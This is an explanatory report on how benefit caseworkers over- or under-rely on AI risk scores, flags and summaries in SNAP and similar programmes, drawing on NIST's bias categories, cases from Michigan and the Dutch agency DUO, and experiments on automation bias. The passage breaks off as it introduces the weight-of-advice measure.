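# Human-cognitive bias in caseworkers' use of AI for benefit decisions

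## Caseworkers, AI outputs and human-cognitive bias

A caseworker is a person who assesses, advises on or decides individual claims for public support, such as food assistance, unemployment pay or home care. In a growing number of benefit offices, caseworkers see outputs from artificial intelligence (AI), such as risk scores, predictions, answers about the rules and file summaries, but still make the decisions themselves. Human-cognitive bias is the systematic error that arises when people misperceive an AI output, give it the wrong weight in a decision, or use it to fill gaps in what they know about a claimant. It is distinct from training-data bias, in which a model learns systematic error from unrepresentative, mislabelled or historically unequal data. A model without training-data bias can still contribute to bad decisions if people misread its output.

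Agencies emphasize the caseworker's role when they explain such software to the public. Blake reported in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have said their new tools assist staff in deciding on food benefits and do not replace them. How much this protects claimants depends on how caseworkers use the output.

### One claim, step by step

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 36 million people in low-income US households buy food. State agencies run the programme, and their caseworkers decide whether a household is eligible and how much it gets, based on its income, expenses and circumstances. Suppose a mother of two with a part-time job applies.

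AI can already play a part in the form that begins a benefit claim. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini to streamline how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim, and that some states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Claimants use these tools themselves, but the caseworker has to judge whether the resulting form is complete.

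The next step is to check the evidence, which includes pay stubs, a lease, utility bills and perhaps proof of childcare costs. Software can compare the wages on a pay stub with the figure in the agency's system and mark a mismatch. The caseworker decides which document to believe and whether to ask for another. Axios noted that a small discrepancy, such as slightly different income figures on two aid applications, can cause people to lose benefits for which they qualify.

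In the interview, the caseworker asks the mother about her household and her work. An AI output can affect this conversation through the caseworker, who may have seen a flag beforehand and chosen questions to match, or may look up a rule with a chatbot while the mother waits. The caseworker judges whether the mother's explanation settles the matter.

The caseworker then decides on eligibility and amount. Some states add a check before paying, which Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, calls preauthorization review. An experienced colleague reviews the preliminary decision and returns the case to the original caseworker if it contains an error. Michigan uses AI at this step, which is closer to an award or refusal than any other use of AI in this process. The Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) combines AI with rule-based indicators, and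 Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) described employees going through cases line by line with the tool before the state pays. A department spokesperson said that the eligibility specialist "remains responsible for every eligibility decision".

Checks continue after the award. Households have to renew their eligibility periodically. Each month, state administrators also draw a random sample of households on SNAP, and auditors re-examine their files and interview their members again. Nevada uses a system from the software company SAS that scores potential errors across the caseload, so that workers can start with the cases most likely to contain mistakes. A worker then has to open the file and establish whether the payment is wrong.

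When a household's information is wrong or incomplete, someone has to judge why. The federal quality-control codes that Chohlas-Wood lists separate information that a household did not report from information that it withheld. If the household withheld information, caseworkers can only refer it for investigation of an "intentional program violation". An AI flag cannot show whether an applicant forgot or lied, because two conflicting income figures look the same in either case. Michigan has already gotten this judgment wrong with MiDAS, an earlier system for unemployment insurance. According to Blake, the state used it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people of fraud in two years, and when it reviewed 22,000 of its fraud determinations, it found no fraud in 93 percent of them.

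### What each kind of output leaves out

A risk score or flag directs a caseworker's attention but can contain little information. The risk model that Chohlas-Wood used estimates, from past cases, the probability that a payment is off by more than a set tolerance, which was $56 in fiscal year 2024. Its inputs are household size, income, deductions, housing costs, the size of the benefit relative to the maximum, and the time since the last approval. A high score therefore does not show where any error is, whether the household got too much or too little, or who made the mistake, and the case may contain no error.

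A flag is more specific. In the design that Chohlas-Wood envisions, a large language model (software that processes and generates text) compares the documents in the file with the caseworker's entries and the state's written policy, then shows the reviewer the particular discrepancy. It cannot detect anything that leaves no trace in the file, such as a job the applicant never mentioned. It is unclear how much Michigan's staff see when MiCARA flags a case. ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), a letter to the state's health department, requests records on whether staff can view the tool's reasoning or only its output. The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case in error.

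A prediction or category concerns a person's future or level of need, such as how long a job-seeker will stay unemployed. Agencies use such predictions for profiling, or sorting people into groups for support or checks. The output omits anything the model has no field for, and often the reason for the result. Arkansas used an algorithm to determine home-care benefits under Medicaid, and thousands of residents lost hours of care. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued the state over it, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on staff could explain how the algorithm worked. Caseworkers in that position can hardly defend or correct the results they pass on.

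When a caseworker asks a chatbot a policy question, the answer depends on the facts in the question. Someone who asks whether a student can get SNAP, without mentioning that the student has a small child, may get an accurate answer that doesn't apply to that student. Language models also produce false statements in fluent prose. In three focus groups, the American Public Human Services Association (APHSA) asked 13 current and recent SNAP participants about a chatbot for customers or staff. Its August 2025 brief, *AI-Powered SNAP Modernization*, reports that they generally thought a chatbot could help with very straightforward cases but doubted it could help with complex ones. The sample is too small to prove much, but complex cases are the ones in which a caseworker has the most reason to ask.

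AI can save caseworkers reading and writing by condensing a long file into a paragraph or drafting a letter or case note. Omissions are hard to notice, because a caseworker who reads only the summary cannot tell that it leaves out a doctor's letter on page 40 of the file. A draft refusal creates a further problem because it already includes the reasons, so the caseworker edits an argument instead of building one.

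### NIST's definition and its three categories

This report uses the term "human-cognitive bias" as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk management framework published in January 2023, divides AI bias into three categories: systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive. Each can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent.

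Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, trace systemic bias to institutional procedures and practices that favour some social groups and disadvantage others. This can happen simply because most people follow the existing rules. An example would be an online claim form that a blind applicant cannot use. Computational and statistical bias lies in data and algorithms. It often arises when a sample does not represent the population, for example if an agency built a risk model on city households and applied it to farm workers.

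NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) defines human-cognitive bias in terms of how an individual or group "perceives AI system information to make a decision or fill in missing information", and how people think about an AI system's purposes and functions. The definition does not mention error, but Schwartz and colleagues write that human biases reflect systematic errors in thought, which come from mental shortcuts that are often useful. They warn that because people apply these shortcuts without noticing, raising awareness of a bias does not ensure control over it. According to NIST's notice on the framework, the agency is now revising it after a White House plan of July 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change.

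The definition covers errors of perception, such as when a caseworker sees a high risk score on the mother's claim and takes it to mean that she has probably lied. The model estimated only that the payment may be off by more than $56, and the cause could be the agency's own typing error.

A caseworker can understand the AI's output and still make the wrong decision. For example, the software may flag a claimant's stated income as too low, but a letter from her employer explains that her hours fell in March. The caseworker may still cut her benefit after reading the letter.

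Caseworkers can also use a score to fill in missing information. For example, if a claimant's file has no record of her work in February, a caseworker might see her high score and conclude that she had an undeclared job, using the score in place of evidence that nobody has collected. NIST's own example comes from policing, where a person's neighbourhood can influence how likely the authorities think that person is to be a suspect.

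Caseworkers' beliefs about a tool's purpose also matter, and Michigan officials have described that purpose in more than one way. Michigan Advance reported that David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, presented the case-reading tool MiCARA to state senators as a way to make accurate payments. According to the ACLU of Michigan's letter, he also spoke of targeting the cases "most likely for fraud". A caseworker who thinks MiCARA detects fraud will probably be more suspicious of the same flagged case than one who thinks it checks for errors.

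### Four named biases

Automation bias is a more specific pattern in which people defer too much to an automated output despite contrary evidence, or fail to look for such evidence. The caseworker who cut the benefit with the employer's letter in hand showed this bias, and so would one who never opened the letter. Schwartz and colleagues' glossary has no entry for automation bias but includes a related term, "automation complacency", in which people over-rely on automated systems or lose skill by doing so.

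Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice because an algorithm produced it. For example, a caseworker might ignore software that flags a pay stub as questionable, but act if a colleague raised the same concern.

Selective adherence means following advice more often when it matches a stereotype or prior belief about the person. A caseworker might accept fraud flags on recent immigrants but double-check those on pensioners. Anchoring means staying too close to the first figure or answer seen. If the software estimates monthly income at $400 but the pay stubs add up to $600, an anchored caseworker might settle on $450.

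Overreliance is following an AI output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Following an output, or overriding it by departing from the system's recommendation, therefore does not by itself show bias. Selective adherence can lead the same caseworker to overrely on outputs for some claimants and underrely on them for others, a pattern that would not show up in an office-wide average.

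### Payment errors and the push for AI

Money explains much of the timing. The federal government has historically paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. The federal budget law of 2025 (H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act) makes states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more pay a share from October 2027. The share is 5 percent of benefit costs for states with error rates from 6 to just under 8 percent, 10 percent for rates from 8 to just under 10, and 15 percent for rates of 10 or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026). The error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits. Each state's first contribution will be based on the lower of its rates for fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so states had until September 2026 to reduce their rates. A Senate Agriculture Committee bill would delay the start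 by a year, but the House version would not. Staff also cost states more now, since the states' share of administrative costs rose from about half to 75 percent in October 2026.

Most states are well above the threshold. The national error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent, and improper payments came to $10.1 billion (Richardson, 2026, *USDA*). *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026) reports that nine states had rates low enough to escape the charge and several dozen may have to pay, although the errors are mostly unintentional. Michigan cut its rate from 13.00 percent in fiscal year 2022 to 9.53 percent in 2024 (8.03 points in overpayments and 1.50 in underpayments). State of Michigan (2025) still estimated that the law would cost the state's economy $415 million.

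Agencies also have too few frontline SNAP staff for their workload, according to APHSA, and stricter work requirements and more frequent renewals will add to that workload in 2027. The agencies APHSA studied favour internal tools that experts supervise closely. APHSA told its focus groups that SNAP policy did not allow AI to make decisions, so AI tools can only inform the person who decides.

States are buying these tools. Blake reported that Nevada has spent about $1 million on its SAS system, West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same technology, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning. Early results have been modest. Michigan's 17,500 reviews in three months turned up $150,000 in potential errors, less than $9 per review. SAS, which sells the system Nevada uses, credits it with helping the state's caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments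 over the first two months.

The error rate does not count eligible households that the agency wrongly turned away. ACLU of Michigan argues that this gives states an incentive to err on the side of denial. The argument needs some qualification, because the rate does count underpayments, so a caseworker who wrongly reduces an award can raise it. But an agency's error rate could still fall while its caseworkers relied on false flags to refuse eligible families.

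The economic case for AI review also assumes that reviewers never make a correct payment wrong by accepting a false flag. Chohlas-Wood simulated preauthorization review on federal quality-control data and found that, in the typical jurisdiction where both methods could bring the error rate below 6 percent, reviewing by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining scores with AI flags. In the simulation, four in five flags are correct, and a reviewer who checks a correct flag fixes the error 80 percent of the time. A false flag only takes up five minutes of the reviewer's time.

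## How this bias differs from bias in training data

When software wrongly flags a correct claim and a reviewer accepts the flag, the claim can be refused. Training-data bias may explain why the software flagged the claim, and human-cognitive bias may explain why the reviewer agreed. The two biases can harm the same people, but they differ in where the error enters, how it is passed on, which test reveals it and what would correct it.

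Training-data bias enters before any caseworker sees the claim, when developers collect and label past cases. It becomes part of the model, so every office that uses the software gets the same error, even when staff leave. An auditor can find it without observing caseworkers, by running the model on claims whose correct answer is known and counting the false flags in each group. Correcting it means changing the data, the labels or the model.

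Human-cognitive bias arises when caseworkers read and use a model's output. Their instructions, workload and software layout can reduce or worsen it, so two offices with identical software may show different amounts of bias. Auditors cannot detect it by running the model; they need records of what caseworkers decided after seeing the output. Any correction has to change how caseworkers read and use that output. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) makes the same distinction between this bias and bias in training data for fraud examiners in US federal agencies, and argues that audits should cover how people use a tool as well as whether the model is accurate.

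Developers could try to cancel out a caseworker's bias by adjusting the model, but a benefit agency would then be showing different scores for similar claims. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) describes a hypothetical judge who, given the same recommendation, is more lenient to women than to men. If a woman and a man should both receive a decision of 0.4, on a scale where higher is more favourable, the algorithm has to recommend 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man. The adjustment would also produce the wrong decisions as soon as a caseworker without the same bias took over the file.

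### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose an agency receives 900 correct claims from each of two groups, A and B (all figures are invented). Any flag on these claims is false, and if a caseworker upholds it, the agency wrongly refuses the claimant.

| Scenario | False flags, A and B | Share upheld, A and B | Wrongly refused, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven caseworkers | 90 and 90 | 20% and 40% | 18 and 36 |
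| Uneven model | 90 and 180 | 20% and 20% | 18 and 36 |
| Both faults | 90 and 180 | 20% and 40% | 18 and 72 |

Suppose a model flags 10 percent of correct claims in group A and caseworkers uphold 20 percent of those flags, so 2 percent of the group's correct claims are refused. In group B, 4 percent would be refused if caseworkers upheld 40 percent of the flags instead, or if the model flagged 20 percent of correct claims instead. The source of the bias therefore cannot be identified from refusal rates alone.

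The model wrongly flags 10 percent of correct claims in each group, so an audit of the model alone would pass the agency whose caseworkers treat the groups unevenly. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) makes the general point that when people don't strictly follow an algorithm, their decisions may fail a fairness requirement that the algorithm's output meets.

A partial repair can also mislead the agency. If the agency has both faults, wrongful refusals in group B fall from 72 to 36 whether it repairs only the model or only the caseworkers' decisions. Either way, the agency sees a large improvement and may stop there, with group B still refused at twice the rate of group A.

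Human-cognitive bias need not involve groups, so equal figures for two groups would not show that caseworkers are free of it. If they upheld 20 percent of 90 false flags in each group, there would be no gap, but 36 people in all would still lose their benefit because a caseworker accepted a false flag.

Accuracy figures can also hide this bias. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which the way software presented its advice changed how much evidence people required before deciding, without changing their overall performance. Expertise made participants better at telling cases apart but did not prevent this shift. The experiment did not involve benefit decisions, but the shift would matter there because a caseworker who starts to refuse more correct claims and pay fewer incorrect ones can keep the same accuracy.

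An experiment on hiring and lending provides some evidence of what happens when an organisation corrects bias only in the model. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. Some worked alone, some with a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and some with a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The professionals made the final decisions, and they were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, and their own stated preferences influenced them about as much with a model as without one.

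A model that uses gender can lead to more equal decisions. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) found that giving participants in a laboratory prediction task predictions that took gender into account reduced the average gender gap in their decisions. An auditor who objected to any use of gender would have rejected the more helpful model.

### Comparing people with the same score and the same facts

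An auditor can isolate the bias caseworkers add by comparing their decisions on people from both groups who have the same score and the same relevant facts. In the invented example, the auditor would look only at flagged correct claims. If the caseworkers are uneven, they uphold 20 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B, so the comparison reveals the fault. If the model is uneven but the caseworkers are even, the two shares are equal, and the auditor has to look for the fault in the flags.

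*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) gives this comparison a formal basis. In it, direct discrimination means that a decision-maker treats two otherwise identical people differently because of their group. Systemic discrimination arises when discrimination in an earlier decision has changed the information the decision-maker sees.

A hiring experiment measured both kinds of bias. Hiring managers rated fictitious applicants with a male name and a recommendation letter written for a man, with a female name and the same letter, or with a female name and a letter written for a woman. Changing only the name made no significant difference. But applicants with the male name and letter got wages 21 percent higher than those with the female name and letter, so almost all of the gap came from the letters.

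A benefit agency could copy this design by giving caseworkers test files. It would first change only the claimant's name, keeping the score fixed, to measure the caseworkers' contribution to the bias. It would then replace the score with the one the model produces for the other group, to measure the model's contribution. Test files would also let the agency keep the facts the same, whereas in real records people with the same score rarely have the same facts.

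Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared real decisions about people with the same risk score, though the decisions were about bail in Kentucky, not benefits. From June 2011 the state recommended that judges not set money bail for any defendant with a risk score below 14, but judges could still decide otherwise. If they had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

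Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, rather than because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed each judge to have a separate response to the recommendation, the difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Something similar could happen in benefits if the office serving group B's neighbourhood were stricter with everybody. Telling each caseworker to treat A and B alike would then achieve little, and the agency would have to make its offices apply the same standard.

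The Dutch agency DUO, which pays student grants, is a much closer comparison to benefits. DUO checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents actually lived away from them. A risk profile gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. An employee then went down the list of students and manually chose whom to check. That employee did not decide on the grant, but a home visit could lead DUO to reclaim it.

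Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) followed students through each stage, mainly using group-level data on 248,650 grant recipients in 2014. The profile labelled students with a non-European migration background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. An audit of the profile alone would have missed the larger disparity that came afterwards, when students were picked for checks. Among high-risk students, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be picked, and among low-risk students 1.8 times as likely.

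The manual stage made the disparity worse, but this does not establish human-cognitive bias, because students in the same risk category had different circumstances. For example, DUO's work instructions excluded student houses from home visits, and employees considered whether a student was registered with relatives and how much floor space each resident had. If students of Dutch origin lived in student houses more often than other students, an employee who followed the instructions exactly would have produced a disparity. Algorithm Audit found no sign that the bias of individual officials was responsible, but it did not investigate how the disparity arose.

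Other evidence suggests that the employees were a source of bias. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* describes a report which found that it was known as early as 2010 that DUO staff mainly picked vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for home visits. Group-level data cannot show how much this contributed to the gap. An auditor would need to match individual students on housing type, family registration and floor space, and then check whether the gap remained.

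Comparing decisions about people with the same score can also miss discrimination in the score itself. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, imagine that 20 percent of defendants would reoffend in both the Black and white groups. A malicious designer sorts the Black defendants into groups with a 10, 20 or 40 percent risk but ignores individual information about the white defendants and scores them all at 20 percent. The scores are accurate on average, yet a judge who detains everyone above 30 percent will detain only Black defendants. Because the judge treats people with the same score identically, the comparison doesn't reveal the discrimination, so an auditor also has to check what information the designer left out.

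### How decisions become training data

The two biases are connected because the agency's decisions can become training data for the next model. When a caseworker wrongly upholds a flag, the agency records a correct claim as incorrect. If developers later train a model on those records, the training data will include that wrong label.

In the invented example, an agency with uneven caseworkers but an even model ends the year with 18 correct claims labelled incorrect in group A and 36 in group B. Suppose the next model, trained on these labels, produces false flags in the same proportion, 90 in A and 180 in B. If the caseworkers treat flags as before, they now wrongly refuse 18 people in A and 72 in B. The gap between the groups has tripled, from 18 people to 54, and replacing every caseworker would no longer remove it. A real model would probably shift less, because its labels would also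 include many claims that really were incorrect.

Agencies may not notice such mistakes, because a wrongful refusal and a justified one look the same in the records unless the claimant appeals. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes the same problem in bail and lending, where mistakes become visible only after a lenient decision. Nobody learns, for example, whether a rejected borrower would have repaid the loan.

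Selective checking also distorts records of misuse. DUO found a lot of misuse among students with a non-European migration background, but Algorithm Audit attributes this largely to how often DUO checked them. Algorithm Audit could not establish whether these students misused the grant more often than others, because DUO's random sample was too small. DUO's profile was a set of rules and did not learn from these findings, but a model trained on them would have learned which students DUO checked most often.

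Random selection can break this part of the loop. After journalists exposed the disparities, the Dutch education minister suspended the algorithm and DUO began choosing students for home visits at random, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*. But a person still judges what each visit shows, and random selection would not remove any bias in those judgments from the labels. Erasmus Magazine reports that DUO had earlier seen "a certain bias" in its external inspectors' reports.

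Pagan and Baumann (2023) found in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a model's bias. One reason a loop can reduce bias is that people may have information the model lacks, a possibility that *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes in its account of the loop. For example, if an employer's letter explains a drop in income and the caseworker clears the flag, the next model is trained on a correct label.

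People can also correct a biased output when they use it, as caseworkers in Sweden and in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, appear to have done with some of their models' disparities. Recruiters did so in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which used logs from a recruitment platform to measure gender fairness at each stage, with higher scores meaning more equal treatment. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own and 0.791 once recruiters had chosen among them, slightly below the 0.813 for recruiters who searched without recommendations. Removing people from a process because they are biased could therefore also remove their corrections of the AI's bias.

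### Is the distinction artificial?

People choose the training data, decide what the model should predict and write the labels, so bias in training data is arguably human too. According to Lighthouse Reports, for example, the 315 inputs to Rotterdam's model for predicting welfare fraud included caseworkers' subjective assessments of benefit recipients. If a caseworker wrote that a claimant seemed evasive, the remark could raise the claimant's risk score, and a colleague might then take the score as independent confirmation of the same suspicion.

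The objection is right about origins, and NIST's categories also allow several kinds of bias to operate in one system. But the distinction concerns where an error enters a particular decision, which determines what the agency can do about it. In Rotterdam, removing the subjective assessments from the model would stop old suspicions from raising new scores, but a caseworker could still read too much into a score based on other data.

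The line between the two kinds of bias depends partly on the question being studied. Bohren and colleagues treat a system as a chain of decisions and let the analyst choose which ones to include. An auditor who studies only the final decision will count a colleague's remark from an earlier interview as part of the information, while one who includes the interview will count it as a human decision and can test it for bias. DUO's instruction to skip student houses, which could be corrected by rewriting it, is harder to classify because it is neither something a model learned nor an employee's error of judgement.

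In practice, the right answer is often disputed. The invented example assumes that all 1,800 claims are correct. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers under European law must protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy, and that courts judge discrimination largely by context. It is therefore hard to prove that an AI output has unduly influenced someone, because there may be no agreed unbiased outcome for comparison. Benefit agencies face this problem more with questions such as whether two people live as a couple than with a miscopied wage. The same-score comparison is still useful for such questions because it can show that caseworkers treat like claims differently, even if nobody knows which decision was right. However, it cannot detect an error that they make equally often in both groups.

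## Why people rely too much or too little on AI, and how reliance is measured

Caseworkers who give an AI output too much or too little weight can make the same mistake about every group of claimants. Researchers have proposed several causes, and each would lead to different behaviour in a benefit office, but almost none of the experimental evidence comes from such offices. The participants were mostly online workers, with a few doctors and soldiers, and none of them awarded or refused a benefit. Their results are better evidence that these causes exist than of how strongly they affect caseworkers.

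### Proposed causes

One cause of relying too much on AI is the wish to save mental effort. Checking an output takes work, while accepting it may take only a click. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop: How Humans Evaluate AI-Generated Suggestions* (unrelated to Ugale's paper of the same main title). They paid 2,784 online workers to check suggested greenhouse gas figures for company reports. The researchers had prepared the suggestions and planted errors in some, but presented them as figures an AI had extracted from the reports. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter a figure rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. Their accuracy was no lower, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions.

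This cause predicts that caseworkers will override the AI less often when the software requires a written justification for overriding it but not for accepting its advice, and that they will accept its advice more often when files are thick and queues are long. But overload can also have the opposite effect. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that some overloaded users defer to the AI while others stop using it, and that nobody yet knows why they differ.

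People may also follow wrong advice because they believe the machine is better at the task than they are, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*. A caseworker with this belief would accept the software's income figure over a pay stub even with plenty of time to check, so a lighter workload would not help much. In the greenhouse gas experiment, participants who had expressed favourable views of AI in an earlier survey missed more errors and were less accurate. This correlation does not show that their views caused the errors, and what people say about a tool is a poor guide to how they use it. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the British public sector, found that some officials used algorithms despite misgivings, while others trusted an algorithm but did not use it.

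A third explanation is a weaker sense of responsibility, sometimes called a "moral buffer". A caseworker who cuts a family's food benefit on a system's recommendation can feel that the system made the decision. If so, caseworkers should make harsh decisions more readily with a recommendation than without one. The evidence for this is indirect. Zerilli and colleagues report that holding people accountable for their decisions seems to counteract some automation bias. But accountability could increase reliance where supervisors question caseworkers who override the software and never those who follow it, because following it would then be the safest way to avoid blame. Researchers have studied blame and supervision among caseworkers in job centres.

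Motivated reasoning means scrutinising a conclusion less when it is the one you wanted or expected. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion paid less attention to its reasoning. Zerilli and colleagues found a version of this among officials, which they call the "just like I thought" phenomenon. A caseworker who already doubts a claimant would accept a fraud flag without opening the employer's letter, while one who was surprised by the flag would read the letter closely. If the doubt rests on a stereotype, accepting the flag is an example of selective adherence.

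Anchoring should pull caseworkers towards the first figure they see, even if they have a low opinion of the software. An income estimate should therefore influence a caseworker's total more if it appears on the screen before they have added up the pay stubs than if it appears afterwards. Ziadeh and Knoche found some support for this in studies where people relied more on a recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view.

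Seeing an AI make mistakes can lead to underreliance. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people turned against an algorithm for this reason, even though it outperformed humans overall. Benefit software is vulnerable to this because false flags are much more noticeable than claims it correctly leaves unflagged. A caseworker who spends an hour on a flagged claim and finds nothing wrong will remember it, and may dismiss the next flag even if it is right. However, early mistakes do not always reduce reliance. In the greenhouse gas experiment, participants whose first three suggestions were all wrong treated the later ones much like participants whose first three were all right.

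Because overreliance and underreliance have different causes, reducing one may leave the other unchanged or make it worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public. It found that the military group was less prone to automation bias, but concluded that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. The sceptics in the greenhouse gas experiment caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Similarly, a training course that only warns caseworkers about false flags could help them catch more of those but also lead them to reject more correct flags.

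### How a bare score invites a reason

Gap-filling works differently from deference. When caseworkers see a score without a reason, they tend to assume that there is one. Beck and colleagues draw on a principle from survey research that people expect a system to be logical rather than random, and so assume that its suggestions follow some pattern.

Suppose a claim for housing support arrives with a risk score of 82 out of 100. The caseworker assumes that something in the file produced the score and looks for it. Last year's electricity bill has a second adult's name on it, which would have seemed unremarkable without the score but now suggests an undeclared partner. The bill seems to explain the score, which in turn seems to confirm the caseworker's suspicion.

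The reasoning can fail in two ways. The bill doesn't explain the score if the model never used it, and if the model did use it, the caseworker is counting the same evidence twice. The caseworker may also learn very little from the score about whether the claimant has an undeclared partner. If 40 of every 100 claims with this score contain a payment error, and an undeclared partner causes 5 of those 40 errors, the score alone implies a 5 percent chance of an undeclared partner. The bill may raise that chance, but how much depends on how often honest claimants have similar bills, which the caseworker probably doesn't know.

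Ziadeh and Knoche call a task "inferential" when people must explain a past or present situation without some of the crucial data. People use their own knowledge of the field to make up for what is missing. In a benefit office, that knowledge includes useful experience, such as knowing that landlords are slow to change the names on bills, but it can also include assumptions about which claimants lie.

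A caseworker who fills gaps in this way may still spend a long time on a file and open every document, so records of time spent or pages viewed would not show the problem. There is little direct evidence for this mechanism. Beck and colleagues did not test it, because they could not observe whether participants assumed a pattern behind the suggestions. An agency could test it by attaching randomly chosen scores to copies of the same file and comparing caseworkers' written reasons. If caseworkers who saw high scores found more grounds for suspicion in identical documents, the scores must have caused the difference.

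Explanations can help people decide whether to rely on AI advice only if people are able to judge the explanations. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode 40.0 percent of wrong AI advice when it came without a written explanation and 37.7 percent when it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### From cockpits to clinics

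Research on automation bias began in aviation. The psychologists Mosier and Skitka introduced the term, and in 1998 they and two colleagues published a study of decisions in "high-tech cockpits". Researchers distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, from commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice. If a caseworker sees no warning and so approves a rent of $7,500 that should be $750, that is an omission error. An agency that reviews only flagged claims will never find these errors. A caseworker makes a commission error by accepting a flag that treats a single back payment as regular wages, although the pay stub labels it correctly.

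Medical researchers later measured commission errors by counting how often clinicians gave up a correct judgement after wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found rates of 6 to 11 percent. It also cites a 2017 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of other studies and found that wrong advice from a support system raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26 percent.

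In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7 percent, an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone was right after seeing a correct one. The experts' average error still fell with AI, because it depended on how far each estimate was from the truth, not only on which side of the threshold it fell.

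The 7 percent figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. It is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and this kind of automation bias could not occur, so the rate among estimates at risk must be higher. But no group repeated the task without AI. Experts don't always give identical answers two weeks apart, so some of the 38 might have changed their answer anyway.

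Reviews from the past two years disagree about how general automation bias is. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it persists with new AI tools, though its size varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. Ziadeh and Knoche found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did a task like their real work, and these included all four that found no automation bias. Zerilli and colleagues had written the year before that automation bias affects experts as much as novices.

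The newer finding is more plausible for caseworkers, but it rests on a comparison of a few studies that also differed in other ways. Many of the studies that found automation bias asked for predictions, which are harder than judgements about the present. The pathologists still made some wrong changes, although more than half had over 15 years in the field, so experience can reduce reliance without eliminating these errors. Experiments with online workers therefore probably overstate how often an experienced caseworker accepts a wrong flag on a routine claim. They may be a better guide to how a new recruit uses AI when predicting how long somebody will be out of work.

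Caseworkers are also largely missing from the research. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, 20 of which used lay people or online workers. Zerilli and colleagues were surprised by how little of the literature on automation in public administration dealt with automation bias.

### Weight of advice

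When the output is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards it. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

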